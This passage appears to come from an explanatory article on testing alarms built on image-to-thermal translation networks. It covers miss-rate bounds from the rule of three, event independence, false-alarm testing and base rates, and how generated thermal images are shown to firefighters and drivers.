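P-Flashv2, the system based on heat detectors, recognised all 11 real flashovers at least 45 seconds before they happened, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 24 per cent. With 300 events, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1.0 per cent if the system missed none and about 1.6 per cent if it missed one.

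The events must be independent. The 300 frames in ten seconds of video count as one event if they all show the same pedestrian. The ten test frames in the 2018 flashover study would also count as one event if they came from one fire. Separate fires in the same house, or pedestrians filmed on the same wet night, are only partly independent, because the conditions they share may cause the generator to make the same error every time.

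The limit applies only to the conditions sampled. A developer who has tested 300 daytime encounters needs another 300 after dark to claim a 1 per cent miss rate at night. The developer also has to fix the generator and the alarm threshold before the test, because a perfect score proves little if they adjusted the threshold after a miss and reran the same recordings.

False alarms need their own test on safe events, because an alarm that sounds constantly never misses anything. The rule of three works here too. If the alarm stays silent through 300 hours of safe driving, its false-alarm rate is probably below one per 100 hours. For a fire alarm, the safe events must include fires that grow and then die down, which the training data for P-Flashv2 lacked.

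An alarm with low error rates can still give mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 events are dangerous, and that the alarm misses 1 per cent of these and sounds for 1 per cent of the safe ones. It will give about 50 true alarms and 100 false ones. Whether people will tolerate this depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes them.

The developer should also test two other alarms on the same events, one trained to work directly from the colour image and one that uses a real thermal sensor. When there are few labelled examples, generating an image first might help, as processing did in Turgeman and Tirer's calculation. If it doesn't, the alarm that works directly from the colour image is better, because it doesn't produce a picture that somebody might mistake for a measurement.

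### Showing the image to a person

A translated image meant for display needs to be tested with people. Firefighters or drivers could search some scenes with the original image alone and others with the translation beside it, without seeing any scene twice. Researchers would record how many casualties or pedestrians the participants found, how many they reported that were not there, and how long they took. Asking participants which picture they preferred would not show whether the translation helped them search, since they may well prefer the sharper one.

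The image should be labelled with wording such as "Generated from a colour photograph. Heat not measured." The label should be on the picture itself so that screenshots include it. The image should have no temperature scale unless tests on radiometric images have measured its error in degrees. Marking the areas where the generator's outputs differ from each other would also help, if the marks have proved reliable on real images.

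The original should appear next to the translation at the same size. How much this helps viewers catch errors depends on the direction of translation. If a network colours a thermal image and omits a pedestrian, the warm figure is still visible in the original, and an attentive viewer can find it. If a network turns a photograph into a thermal image and shows a hot door as cold, the photograph doesn't reveal the error, because the door looks ordinary whether it is hot or cold. A generated thermal image may be acceptable as a labelled illustration in a training course, but a firefighter deciding whether to open that door needs a real thermal camera.
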